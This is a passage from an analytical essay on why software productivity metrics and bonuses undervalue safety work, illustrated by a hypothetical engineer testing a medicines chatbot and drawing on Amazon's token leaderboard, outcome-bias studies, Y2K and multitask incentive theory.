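Security-related metrics are on a secondary list under quality, and no other kind of safety is named. Of the four dimensions, impact is the least favourable to preventive work. DX's *Core 4 Benchmarks*, which draws on more than 500 companies, puts the share of time spent on new features, as opposed to maintenance, support and bug fixes, at between 55% and 65%. DX also counts a 14% increase in the time its customers' developers spend on features as a success of the framework. That is a vendor's own figure, and it does not show what those developers spent less time on. They may have spent less time repairing a slow build system, which would benefit everybody, or less time testing, which could do harm that the metric does not include.

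DX's software can calculate these figures in different ways, and the details matter for Ruth. When a customer chooses automatic data for quality, the software uses AI to sort pull requests by purpose and reports the share that fix bugs. For impact, it reports the share that add new capabilities. Suppose the ten people on the chatbot team merge 120 pull requests in the quarter, of which 12 fix bugs and 84 add capabilities. Ruth's test then leads to nine more fixes:

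share of bug fixes = 21 ÷ 129 = 16%, up from 10%

share of new capabilities = 84 ÷ 129 = 65%, down from 70%

The product is safer, but the team looks worse on quality and impact. Its speed rises slightly, from 12 to 12.9 merged pull requests per engineer. A survey on how often releases harmed the service would avoid the apparent drop in quality, and DX offers that option too.

DX acknowledges that speed metrics can frighten developers and encourage bad habits. It recommends balancing pull request counts against the survey, and not setting targets or rewards for them. A company that follows this advice will not mark Ruth down for merging three changes, but a company that applies Open Core Ventures' baseline of 20 a month will.

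### AI tool use and tokens

AI companies charge by the token, so their tools keep exact counts. A dashboard can show how many tokens each engineer uses, or what share of engineers use an AI tool every week. If the company's log includes test runs, Ruth could rank high on token use by accident, because each run of her test makes the chatbot write several thousand replies. Running the test every night could raise her ranking even if nobody had changed the chatbot.

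Amazon's internal ranking, KiroRank, scored employees on their use of Kiro, the company's AI development tool. Some employees set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to raise their rank. The Financial Times first reported this, and Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* and other outlets repeated it. Amazon shut the ranking down on 29 May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*).

Accounts of the ranking differ. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes it as Amazon's own initiative, which followed a target for more than 80% of developers to use AI every week. Lichtenberg says employees built it, and Amazon told him it was a trial version that only some staff used. Amazon also said it discourages using token counts to measure productivity. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*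 (2026), employees could earn internal badges for their AI use, and the company announced that the project had achieved its aim of raising awareness. Several employees thought the real reasons for the shutdown were waste and how easy the ranking was to game.

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), published in October, contains the memo in which Amazon's engineering leaders called such metrics "deeply flawed". They objected mainly that the metrics are disconnected from what matters. They thought it best to judge people by long-term outcomes, but wrote that the company had sometimes instead used input metrics, or throughput metrics such as code changes and reviews. However, they reported that the input metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter" and expected this to continue for some time.

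Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that managers should use the figures to find out why teams at the 10th percentile of AI use are not using it effectively, and whether teams at the 90th percentile deliver more in return for their heavy use. Amazon has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Tilo notes that it is unclear from the memo whether formal reviews or promotion decisions use any of these metrics.

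One passage of the memo, reported by Osmonbekov, could help safety engineers. Under it, an engineer whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why and tell her manager, and the company will treat this as "a finding, not a failing". Ruth has a good case for doing so, because a language model writing the correct answers for her test might make the same mistakes as the chatbot, and the test would then pass replies that a pharmacist would reject.

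AI agents can also do some safety research themselves, which raises token counts steeply. Anthropic gave agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A token count would include all of the agents' work but almost none of the work humans did to choose the problem and write the scoring rules.

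### Ruth and Daniel on one dashboard

| Measure | Ruth's test | Daniel's features | Effect on Ruth's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | A few hundred, or thousands with the data file | Several thousand | Depends on the counting rule |
| Merged pull requests | 3 | 40 | Almost no credit |
| Deployment frequency and lead time | One release instead of four | Finished on time, then held back | Counts as a loss |
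| Change fail rate and recovery time | May prevent a failed launch | May have contained the fault | Possible credit, shared with the team |
| SPACE | Visible in review quality or a count of faults caught | Visible in activity and customer adoption | Depends on the metrics chosen |
| DX Core 4, automatic data | Leads to nine more bug fixes | Adds new capabilities | Team looks worse on two metrics of four |
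| Tokens | High if test runs count | High if he uses agents | Unrelated to the fault she found |

### The case for output metrics

Amazon's leaders defend these metrics by arguing that outcomes can arrive late and be hard to measure or separate from other trends. If fewer children take the wrong dose, the cause could be Ruth's test or clearer labels on the bottles. Managers cannot delay bonuses until someone determines the cause, so they will use some substitute measure. An advantage of a count is that everyone can see how the company arrived at it.

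Counts are also easy to collect because version control already holds the data. According to DX, companies have spent months or years building more ambitious dashboards. Meta, Microsoft and Uber all use pull requests per engineer as a key input for understanding productivity. A sudden fall in the count can reveal that a team is stuck, which is as useful for safety teams as for others. If Ruth's merged changes dropped to zero, her manager might discover that she had been waiting six weeks for access to the model she was supposed to test.

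Counts can also limit favouritism. The number of merged changes is the same whether or not the manager likes the engineer, while written reviews leave room for prejudice. Forsgren and colleagues cite research by Paul, Bosu and Sultana, who found that women receive more negative and fewer positive comments in code reviews. But accurate counts are still unfair if the tasks were unfairly distributed. In Babcock and Recalde's experiments, people asked women more often than men to take on the thankless task. A manager who assigns bias tests this way will lower women's counts without misjudging anyone's code. Forsgren and colleagues note that annual totals also disadvantage people who took parental leave.

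The difficulty of measuring safety work does not prove that a particular safety engineer is doing it well. A manager who ignores all counts has to rely on the engineer's own account of her work. It therefore makes sense for the manager to use counts as a reason to ask questions, as long as he or she will accept answers that do not appear on the dashboard.

### Whether the correlation extends to safety work

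The correlation Amazon's leaders describe is mainly about delivery. They attribute it to rising productivity on the "frontier teams" that have adopted AI most, and say that teams and individuals who are not adopting AI or increasing their output metrics are falling behind. The claim about falling behind looks circular, since output metrics help decide who is behind. Anthropic's "close proxy" also refers to features, bug fixes and pleased users. Neither company's claim covers how well the metrics track the dangers that engineers found or prevented.

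A strong correlation across a whole company can also hide a group in which it does not exist. Take 100 engineers, of whom 95 build features and five work on safety. Among the feature engineers, merged changes correlate with the value of their work at 0.8. Among the safety engineers the correlation is zero. If both groups have the same averages and the same spread, the correlation for the whole company is

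0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76

The company's correlation of 0.76 doesn't show whether the metric works for the five safety engineers, though an analyst who saw it would consider the metric sound. Even if the correlation among those five were −0.8, so that those with the fewest merged changes tended to do the most valuable work, the company's figure would fall only to 0.72.

Teams that merge more may well deliver more, but this may not hold for individuals, since the person with the fewest merges on a good team may be the one who reviews everyone else's work. The correlation may also weaken once pay depends on the number of merges, because people can raise a count without doing the work, as some Amazon staff did for a place in a ranking. Harvey gives the same warning about setting DORA metrics as goals.

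A company could test whether its metrics reflect the value of safety work by asking experienced engineers from other teams to rank its past safety work by value, without seeing any metrics, and comparing their ranking with the counts. The result would probably vary with the kind of work. An engineer who builds automated tests mainly produces code, so her merged changes may track her contribution fairly well. There is little reason to expect a correlation for someone who advises product teams or reviews launches, and it could be negative if the best advice leads colleagues to abandon changes before they merge.

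## Why a harm that did not happen is hard to credit

To rank past safety work by its value, engineers would have to estimate how much harm it prevented. The usual way to put a figure on this is the expected loss, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the loss if it happens. For work that makes an event less likely,

benefit = (probability without the work − probability with the work) × size of the loss

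Suppose the medicines chatbot has a 10% chance of seriously injuring a child in its first year without Ruth's test and a 2% chance with it, and that the company values preventing such an injury at $5 million. The expected benefit of the test is then 8% of $5 million, or $400,000.

Nobody observes these numbers. The company goes through the year once, with the test in place, and sees either an injury or no injury. A year without an injury is compatible with a 2% risk and also with a 40% risk. The size of the loss is a guess too, because an overdose might make one child sleepy for an afternoon or kill several. If the risk without the test were really 3%, the benefit would fall to $50,000, but the company's records would probably look the same.

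### What a quiet year proves

Statisticians often model rare incidents as a Poisson process, in which incidents happen at random but at a steady average rate. The chance of getting through a number of years without an incident is then

probability of no incidents = e^(−rate × years)

Suppose a company has a serious incident every two years on average, a rate of 0.5 a year, and a safety team says its work has halved that rate to 0.25. The next year passes without an incident. The chance of such a year was e^(−0.25), or 0.78, if the team is right, and e^(−0.5), or 0.61, if its work made no difference. The ratio of 0.78 to 0.61, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.28 and measures how strongly the year without an incident supports the team's claim. A manager who previously thought the team had a 50% chance of being right should now put it at 56%.

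To go from 50% to 95% confident that the team has halved the rate of incidents, the manager needs evidence that is about 20 times as likely if the team has halved it as if it hasn't. That takes about 12 years in a row without an incident, and even a team that has halved the rate is unlikely to go that long without one.

| Clean years in a row | Likelihood ratio | A manager who began at 50% should now believe | Chance of this run if the work halves the rate |
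|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 56% | 78% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 68% | 47% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 78% | 29% |
| 12 | 20 | 95% | 5% |

The team will probably have an incident long before the twelfth year. Each incident halves the ratio and cancels the credit from nearly three years without one, because incidents are twice as common if the work is useless. The manager is right to lower his opinion after an incident, but a single incident doesn't prove that the work failed, since a team that halves the rate still has one every four years on average.

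These figures also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they depend on everyone knowing the old rate and on nothing else changing. If the number of users doubles in the same year, the rate of incidents may double too. Work that halves the rate would then leave the company with as many incidents as before.

Harms that happen often are much easier to study. Suppose a chatbot shows users a stranger's phone number about 1,000 times a day, and an engineer builds a filter that halves this. Chance alone would move the daily count up or down by about 32, so a drop of 500 is far too large to be luck. Real counts vary more, partly because people use the chatbot less at weekends, but within days the engineer would still have convincing evidence to show at her next review. A colleague who halves the risk of a disaster that happens once in ten years may have prevented more harm, but will have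 no such evidence to show.

### Tests that find nothing and tests that find something

A clean test result has limits similar to those of a clean year. If the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a fraction *p* of questions, the chance that it answers *n* random questions safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three, under which *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

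If Ruth asks 3,000 questions and finds no dangerous reply, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the public asks 20,000 questions a day about doses, that still allows up to 20 dangerous replies daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, she would need three million safe replies. By the same reasoning, a company that has gone one year without an incident cannot rule out a true rate of nearly three incidents a year.

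The rule holds only if the questions are a random sample of what people ask and the test detects every wrong answer. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000. Ruth also picks hard questions on purpose, so the chatbot may do better with ordinary users than in her test. But it may do worse on a kind of question she never thought of, and clean replies to other questions won't reveal this, however many she collects.

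Evaluative work is hard to credit whether or not it finds a fault. Suppose a test costs $50,000 in engineers' time, and there is a 20% chance that the product has a fault that would cost $2 million after launch. Finding the fault means a delay and repairs that cost $150,000. If the test always catches the fault, its average value is

20% × ($2,000,000 − $150,000) − $50,000 = $320,000

The company should pay for this test. However, four times out of five its accounts will show $50,000 spent and nothing found. One time in five they will show $200,000 spent and a late launch, but not the $2 million saved.

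A long series of clean results is also ambiguous. The product may have become safe, the test may be too easy, or Daniel may have started checking the children's doses himself because he knows Ruth will. In the last case, the test finds less because it is working well.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Managers usually know how a decision turned out before they judge it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether knowing the outcome changes what people think of the decision. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students knew the odds, so the result should not have changed their view of the choice.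 They rated it 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

The study was small, and each student saw both versions of the case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it online with 692 people, who each read only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision, and seven said no. Most of the later participants said yes, with an average answer above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". They had already rated the decisions, though, so some may have been justifying their ratings. Only 44 people said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). A company that wants managers to judge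 decisions by their quality rather than their outcomes will probably have to do more than remind them.

This bias favours a team that skips a safety test before a launch that goes well, because the good result makes the decision look sensible. The same bias works against an engineer who asks for a two-week delay to check a serious suspicion and finds nothing, even if anyone with her information should have asked for that delay.

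People give extra credit for caution when they can see the loss it avoided, as another of Baron and Hershey's experiments showed. Forty people rated choices between sums of money on a scale from −30 to 30, this time knowing what the rejected option would have paid. In one case, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. His choice scored 15.1 when people learned that the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when they learned that he would have won. Strictly speaking, the result shouldn't have affected the ratings, because the man didn't know it when he chose. Engineers who prevent accidents rarely get this extra credit, because nobody can tell their managers what would have happened.

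### Near misses

Even a near miss, which comes closest to showing people the accident that did not happen, can be judged much like a success. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examined events in which chance helped avert a failure. Students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much higher than after a failure.

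In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures and gave some of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read the paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option. Surviving a danger, like a year without incidents, is weak evidence that the danger is small, so the near misses could have given them some reason to lower their estimate of the odds. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without having revised that estimate.

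How people respond to a near miss also depends on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, explains that these researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, in which good work prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. Hearing about a resilient near miss makes people take fewer precautions, while hearing about a vulnerable one leaves them about as cautious as people who have heard of no near miss.

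If Ruth tells her manager that the test worked as designed and caught the wrong dose, she gets the credit, but he may conclude that the company is already careful enough. She could say instead that she added the question about small children only because her nephew had been ill that week. He might then see how close the company came to an accident, but he would also think she was lucky.

Leaders can affect which of these readings people adopt. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study by Madsen of two decades of NASA's uncrewed flights. NASA was better at recording near misses, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched in a period when staff reported few near misses. The study is observational, so other changes at NASA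 may explain part of the pattern.

### How voters reward prevention

The experiments above used invented cases, and the people judging them had little at stake. Elections provide evidence from real decisions. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares how Americans voted after federal spending on disaster relief and after federal spending on preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost their crops, while preparedness included flood control and hurricane planning. The data cover nearly all of the 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study compares each county with itself over time and allows for the national swing in each election.

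Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per resident in the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, which is roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Preparedness went unrewarded even though the study suggests that it did a lot of good. Each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total. The standard error implies a wide range for the total, from roughly $3 to $27, but even the low end is well above the dollar spent. These figures are averages, so the next dollar might prevent less damage if the government had already chosen its most urgent projects.

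The reason for this pattern is less certain. Healy and Malhotra list several possible explanations, including that voters cannot see how bad a flood would have been without the new levee, but they did not test this directly. They found that voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, earned no more votes than preparedness did, even though voters could see its results. Voters may therefore care more about receiving a cheque than about whether spending comes before or after the disaster. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending was paid to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward such payments.

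The evidence gave less support to other explanations. Voters ignored preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within one term, so confusion about which president to credit is unlikely to be the main reason. They also ignored both large and small projects, so project size is unlikely to be the main reason either.

When an engineer restores a crashed service, her colleagues and customers know that she helped them. Ruth prevented some children from receiving the wrong dose, but those children don't know about her, and nobody could find out who they were.

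Voters judge officials by their actions as well as by results. Gasper and Reeves (2011) examined elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, which no politician can control, but responded far more strongly to what those officials did about it.

Voters can also support prevention when a recent disaster is on their minds. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California's voters approved a plan to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second figure seems to count only first choices, but this is unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

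Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the September 2001 attacks as an exception to underinvestment in prevention. Passengers see it every time they fly, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may even have encouraged too much of it. Visible prevention can therefore attract credit whether or not it works. A safety team might likewise win more praise for a prominent warning on the chatbot's first screen than for correcting the doses.

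### The year-2000 problem

The best-known dispute about prevention in software is over the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent about US$300 billion preparing, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* describes how some people praised the effort and others called it hype and corporate greed.

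The quiet New Year could not settle whether the repairs had been necessary. Both believers in the repairs and sceptics had expected the repaired computers to work, so the outcome was about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

The economist Quiggin (2005) made a more careful case against the spending. He accepted that it had prevented some relatively minor problems and brought some side benefits, but argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K compliance was wasted. He argued that organisations could have waited for errors to appear and then repaired them, a policy called "fix on failure", and that they had enough evidence to choose this policy by early 1999.

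Two observations support him. Computers had started making calculations about 2000 well before the date, and the research firm Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would occur early, yet 1999 passed without serious incidents, as Quiggin notes in *Y2K*. There was also something like a comparison group, because some schools, businesses and whole countries had done little to prepare. The Conversation names South Korea and Russia among the countries that did little and still avoided serious problems. The two sides had predicted different outcomes for these places, so the lack of disasters there is much stronger evidence than the lack of disasters at a well-prepared bank.

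The comparison is imperfect, though, because The Conversation points out that software makers had distributed their repairs worldwide, which protected people who had made no effort themselves. We cannot learn what uncorrected software would have done from a Russian office whose supplier had already corrected its software. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare unprepared organisations that used updated software with others that used unrepaired software.

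Quiggin's argument is persuasive about much of the checking that individual organisations did, especially late in the decade and on minor systems. It is less persuasive about the repairs to widely used software, because the countries that "did nothing" used that software too. His most useful point is that the alternative to prevention is rarely doing nothing. A fair estimate of the benefit compares the work with the cheapest sensible alternative, which for ordinary software is often to wait for a fault and repair it quickly.

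### When managers should doubt a claim of prevention

A manager has good reason to doubt a team that says it prevented a disaster. A team that achieved nothing can say this as easily as a team that did excellent work, and after a quiet year nobody can contradict either of them. The claim alone should therefore not change the manager's mind. If the manager pays bonuses for such claims, teams will make more of them and give larger estimates of the losses avoided.

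The people making the claim also tend to choose the numbers. Ruth can turn a benefit of $50,000 into $400,000 by assuming that the risk without her test was 10% instead of 3%. She may do this sincerely, since people who look for dangers all day may come to think they are common. Prevention can also harm other people. In the three weeks the chatbot was not on sale, some parents may have guessed a dose that it would have given correctly.

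Baron and Hershey give the sceptic some support. They accept that judging a decision by its outcome can be reasonable when the evaluator has little other useful information, especially if the decision makers have a motive to mislead the evaluator about what they knew. Both conditions are common in performance reviews. The bias Baron and Hershey demonstrated was in people who knew everything relevant and still let the outcome sway them.

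However, Ruth can support her claim, because anyone at the company can put her question to the old version of the chatbot and see it recommend the adult dose for a small child. Her manager can then estimate what would have happened without her. If parents ask 200 such questions a day and the chatbot gets one in 50 wrong, it gives four dangerous replies a day. If a parent would have complained after a week, Ruth prevented about 28 of them. If nobody would have noticed for six months, she prevented more than 700. Not every parent would have followed the advice, and a pharmacist might have corrected some of those who tried to. The answer is still uncertain, but Ruth and her manager can now check the figures they disagree about.

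The same estimate shows that "fix on failure" is a good alternative when users notice faults quickly and the company can undo the damage, as with a button that does nothing. It is a poor policy for faults that can cause overdoses, because someone may be harmed before the company learns of the fault.

Comparisons can also answer the sceptic. If the company introduces a new safety check for half of its products in January and for the rest in July, the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the check. This works best for harms that occur often. If each product averages one serious incident every two years, even 20 products would have only about five in those six months, too few to show reliably whether the check helped.

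Measuring Daniel's achievements also requires a comparison. If monthly users rose by 5% after he finished his features, some or all of the increase might have come from advertising or a bad flu season. The company could give the features to a random half of its users and compare the two halves within weeks, because people use the chatbot thousands of times a day. If it credits him without running that experiment, it is accepting weaker evidence from him than it demands from Ruth.

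The sceptic's case is strongest against claims about rare disasters that nobody came close to. A security team may say that its controls stopped the theft of a model, although no one knows of any attempt. The team may be right, and the theft may have been the worst thing that could have happened to the company, but another year without a known theft will add almost no evidence. The manager can still judge whether the team had good reasons for its choices at the time, and can do so more fairly if the team wrote down those reasons and its estimate of the risk before anyone knew the outcome.

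## How rewards for measured output draw effort away from safety

Engineers notice which work their managers can credit, and many will do more of it. In the comparison so far, Ruth and Daniel each do the same work whatever the company rewards. But if Ruth is a product engineer who both builds features and tests doses, a bonus for merged changes gives her a reason to spend less time testing next quarter.

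*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. Earlier economic analyses of pay mostly assumed a single task. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which it did not test. Both could be right, because a bonus changes how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

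### A model with two tasks

A simple version of the model has two tasks. Ruth chooses how much effort to put into features (e₁) and into safety (e₂). A unit of effort brings her a reward of r₁ if she spends it on features and r₂ if she spends it on safety. These rewards include money, but also the satisfaction of doing the work. Effort also has a cost to her, such as tiredness and lost evenings:

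cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + g e₁e₂

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more tiring than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, measures how far work on one task makes the other harder. It is positive if the two tasks compete for her time and energy.

Ruth chooses the efforts that make her rewards minus her cost as large as possible:

r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − g e₁e₂

At the best point, a little more effort on either task would add exactly as much to her cost as to her reward. Setting the derivative for each task to zero gives

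r₁ = e₁ + g e₂

r₂ = e₂ + g e₁

Substituting e₂ = r₂ − g e₁ into the first equation, and doing the same in reverse for the second, gives

e₁ = (r₁ − g r₂) ÷ (1 − g²)

e₂ = (r₂ − g r₁) ÷ (1 − g²)

If g is positive, a higher reward for features (r₁) lowers Ruth's safety effort, even though nobody has changed the reward for safety.

For example, suppose g is 0.5 and Ruth gets an intrinsic reward of 0.4 from each task because she enjoys the work and cares about the users. The company then adds a bonus for features.

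| Bonus on features | Feature effort | Safety effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

With a bonus above 0.4, safety effort stays at zero. Ruth's reward for safety is 0.4 throughout, so she cares about it as much in the bottom row as in the top one. She also works harder overall. A manager who sees only features would see her effort on them rise by 150% with the smaller bonus, and would probably call the bonus a success.

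Whether the bonus benefits the company depends on the value of the safety effort it displaces. Each extra unit of feature effort displaces g units of safety effort, which is half a unit here. If the company values a unit of feature effort at 0.6 and a unit of safety effort at 1.2, Ruth's work is worth 0.48 both without the bonus and with a bonus of 0.3, so the company has paid the bonus for no gain. If it valued safety effort any more highly, the bonus would reduce the value of her work.

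AI coding tools can draw effort away from safety in the same way a bonus does. Suppose the company pays Ruth a fixed amount for each merged change, and a coding agent doubles the number she can merge in an hour. An hour on features now earns her twice as much, so a bonus worth 0.15 per unit of effort becomes worth 0.3, and her safety effort drops from 0.17 to 0.07. The company could prevent this by halving the payment for each change, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

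### What the result depends on

The bonus reduces safety effort only if the tasks compete. If g is zero, the bonus of 0.3 raises feature effort from 0.4 to 0.7 and leaves safety effort at 0.4. If g is −0.5, the tasks complement each other, and the same bonus raises feature effort from 0.8 to 1.2 and safety effort from 0.8 to 1.0. The tasks could complement each other if Ruth also used the dose test to debug her features, since running it would then save her time on both.

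What matters here is whether doing one task makes the other harder for Ruth. A chatbot that is both useful and safe may be worth far more to the company than one that is only useful, but testing is just as tiring for her. Holmstrom and Milgrom show the same for teachers. Basic skills and creative thinking may be worth more together, but a bonus for basic skills still draws effort away from creative thinking if teaching one makes teaching the other harder.

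The model also assumes that the bonus doesn't change Ruth's intrinsic reward for safety. She might conclude from the bonus that the company doesn't care about testing and lose some enthusiasm for it, which would make the shift larger. Colleagues who admire careful testers would make it smaller. Ruth also chooses only once in the model, with full knowledge of the rewards. A real engineer learns gradually what her managers reward, so the shift might take several reviews to appear.

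For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom use a more extreme case, in which the worker cares only about the total amount of effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Even the smallest bonus on a measured task then draws all the worker's effort to it. Without a bonus, the worker is content to do a normal day's work and divide it as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the other task perfectly.

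Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely write penalties for lateness into contracts with builders, although delays are common and miserable. A builder facing such a penalty could save time by being less careful and courteous, which is hard to measure under a contract. Commercial buyers do use these penalties, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is because commercial projects are more standardised, which makes quality easier to specify and check.

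### Weaker bonuses and separate jobs

Competition between tasks doesn't always rule out a bonus. If the company can measure features without error and wants some work on both tasks, the best bonus in the two-task version is

bonus = value of feature effort − g × value of safety effort

If features are worth 0.6, safety is worth 1.0 and g is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.1. If safety is worth 1.2 instead, the best bonus is zero. Errors in measuring features reduce the best bonus further, because they make Ruth's pay depend partly on luck.

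The other remedy is to separate the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical workers does best by assigning each task to only one of them. One worker gets the tasks that are easiest to measure, with stronger incentives and more work, and the other gets the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives. At Ruth's company, Daniel would build features for a bonus and Ruth would test doses for a salary. Daniel could not neglect the testing because it would no longer be his job.

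The separation fails if the company later compares Ruth and Daniel on a single scale and pays the top grade twice the normal bonus, because Ruth would then have a reason to ask for feature work again. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that employers can divide tasks less freely than their model assumes, because producing something and maintaining its quality often go together. Daniel decides how carefully to write every feature, and a safety engineer in another team cannot decide that for him.

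An employer can also protect a task it cannot measure by limiting the other tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain some of the rigid rules in bureaucracies. Ruth's manager could take her off feature work for six weeks, so that she has no better-rewarded work than the test. The company would get fewer features, but nobody would have to measure the value of the test.

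### Evidence from factories and offices

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite patterns in contracts that fit their theory. In fast food, franchise holders keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. This makes sense if the company worries that managers on commission would neglect the long-term value of restaurants they do not own. But such patterns can have other causes, and they do not show that anyone shifted effort.

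A more direct test has to measure work that the employer doesn't see. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, hired secret inspectors to do this. They studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who packed or finished products such as clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded how many units each worker produced, but they checked no more than 5% for defects and didn't trace defects to individual workers. Each worker spent one round with a bonus for exceeding an hourly target and another with only an encouraging letter. The inspectors recorded every defect and who had made it.

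The bonus, worth about 40% of base pay, raised output by 16% compared with the letter alone. The average defect rate, measured as a share of possible mistakes, was 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. This difference is borderline statistically significant, but comparing each worker with himself or herself gives a clearer result in the same direction. Together, the average output and defect rates imply that the bonus led to roughly 55% more defects in total.

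The firms' output of good products still rose by more than their output of faulty ones. That trade-off may be acceptable for clocks, but it would be a bad one for a chatbot that advises on medicines, where one fault can do more harm than many features do good.

The effect also depended on how the firms normally paid people. Workers on a flat hourly wage produced 29% more with the bonus, and their defect rate roughly doubled. Workers who were already paid for each unit they made produced only about 4% more. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in the published version of the study, report that the loss of quality was statistically significant only among the flat-wage workers. Most software engineers earn a salary, so they resemble the flat-wage workers, whose quality suffered most. However, the bonus in Fujian lasted for one working day, and an engineer who neglects safety for a year has more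 reason to fear being found out.

Many other studies have found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues review several, including one by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, where a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could observe it. In another study, Chetty, Saez and Sandor found that when an economics journal paid academics for prompt reviews of papers, they became faster without giving the editor worse recommendations, though their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, a field experiment with data-entry workers, found that piece rates raised quantity and that quality could improve too if the firm monitored it enough.

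Together, these studies support the predicted shift mainly where nobody monitors the unrewarded work. An engineer who skips a test that a launch reviewer will ask for will probably have to explain why. She runs less risk by not asking an unusual question that nobody else would have thought of, and that kind of effort is probably the first to go when a company rewards features more strongly.

### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

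Managers complained about this problem long before economists modelled it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, collects examples of organisations that reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage. In one example, companies hope for total quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects". Kerr attributes much of this to managers' fondness for simple numbers and their focus on whatever is easiest to see.

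His most useful example for safety work is an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its payments by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when the company paid them too little, but few objected to being paid too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" An AI company that counts only user complaints has a similar problem. Users complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, but those who receive a confident wrong answer often don't know it's wrong.

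Kerr also suspected that some managers are getting exactly what they want and only claim to hope for something else. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues more charitably that organisations often have to pursue two conflicting goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. An AI company might reward features because it expects engineers to take care of safety out of conscience. In the two-task model, this works only while the intrinsic reward for safety is large compared with the bonus.

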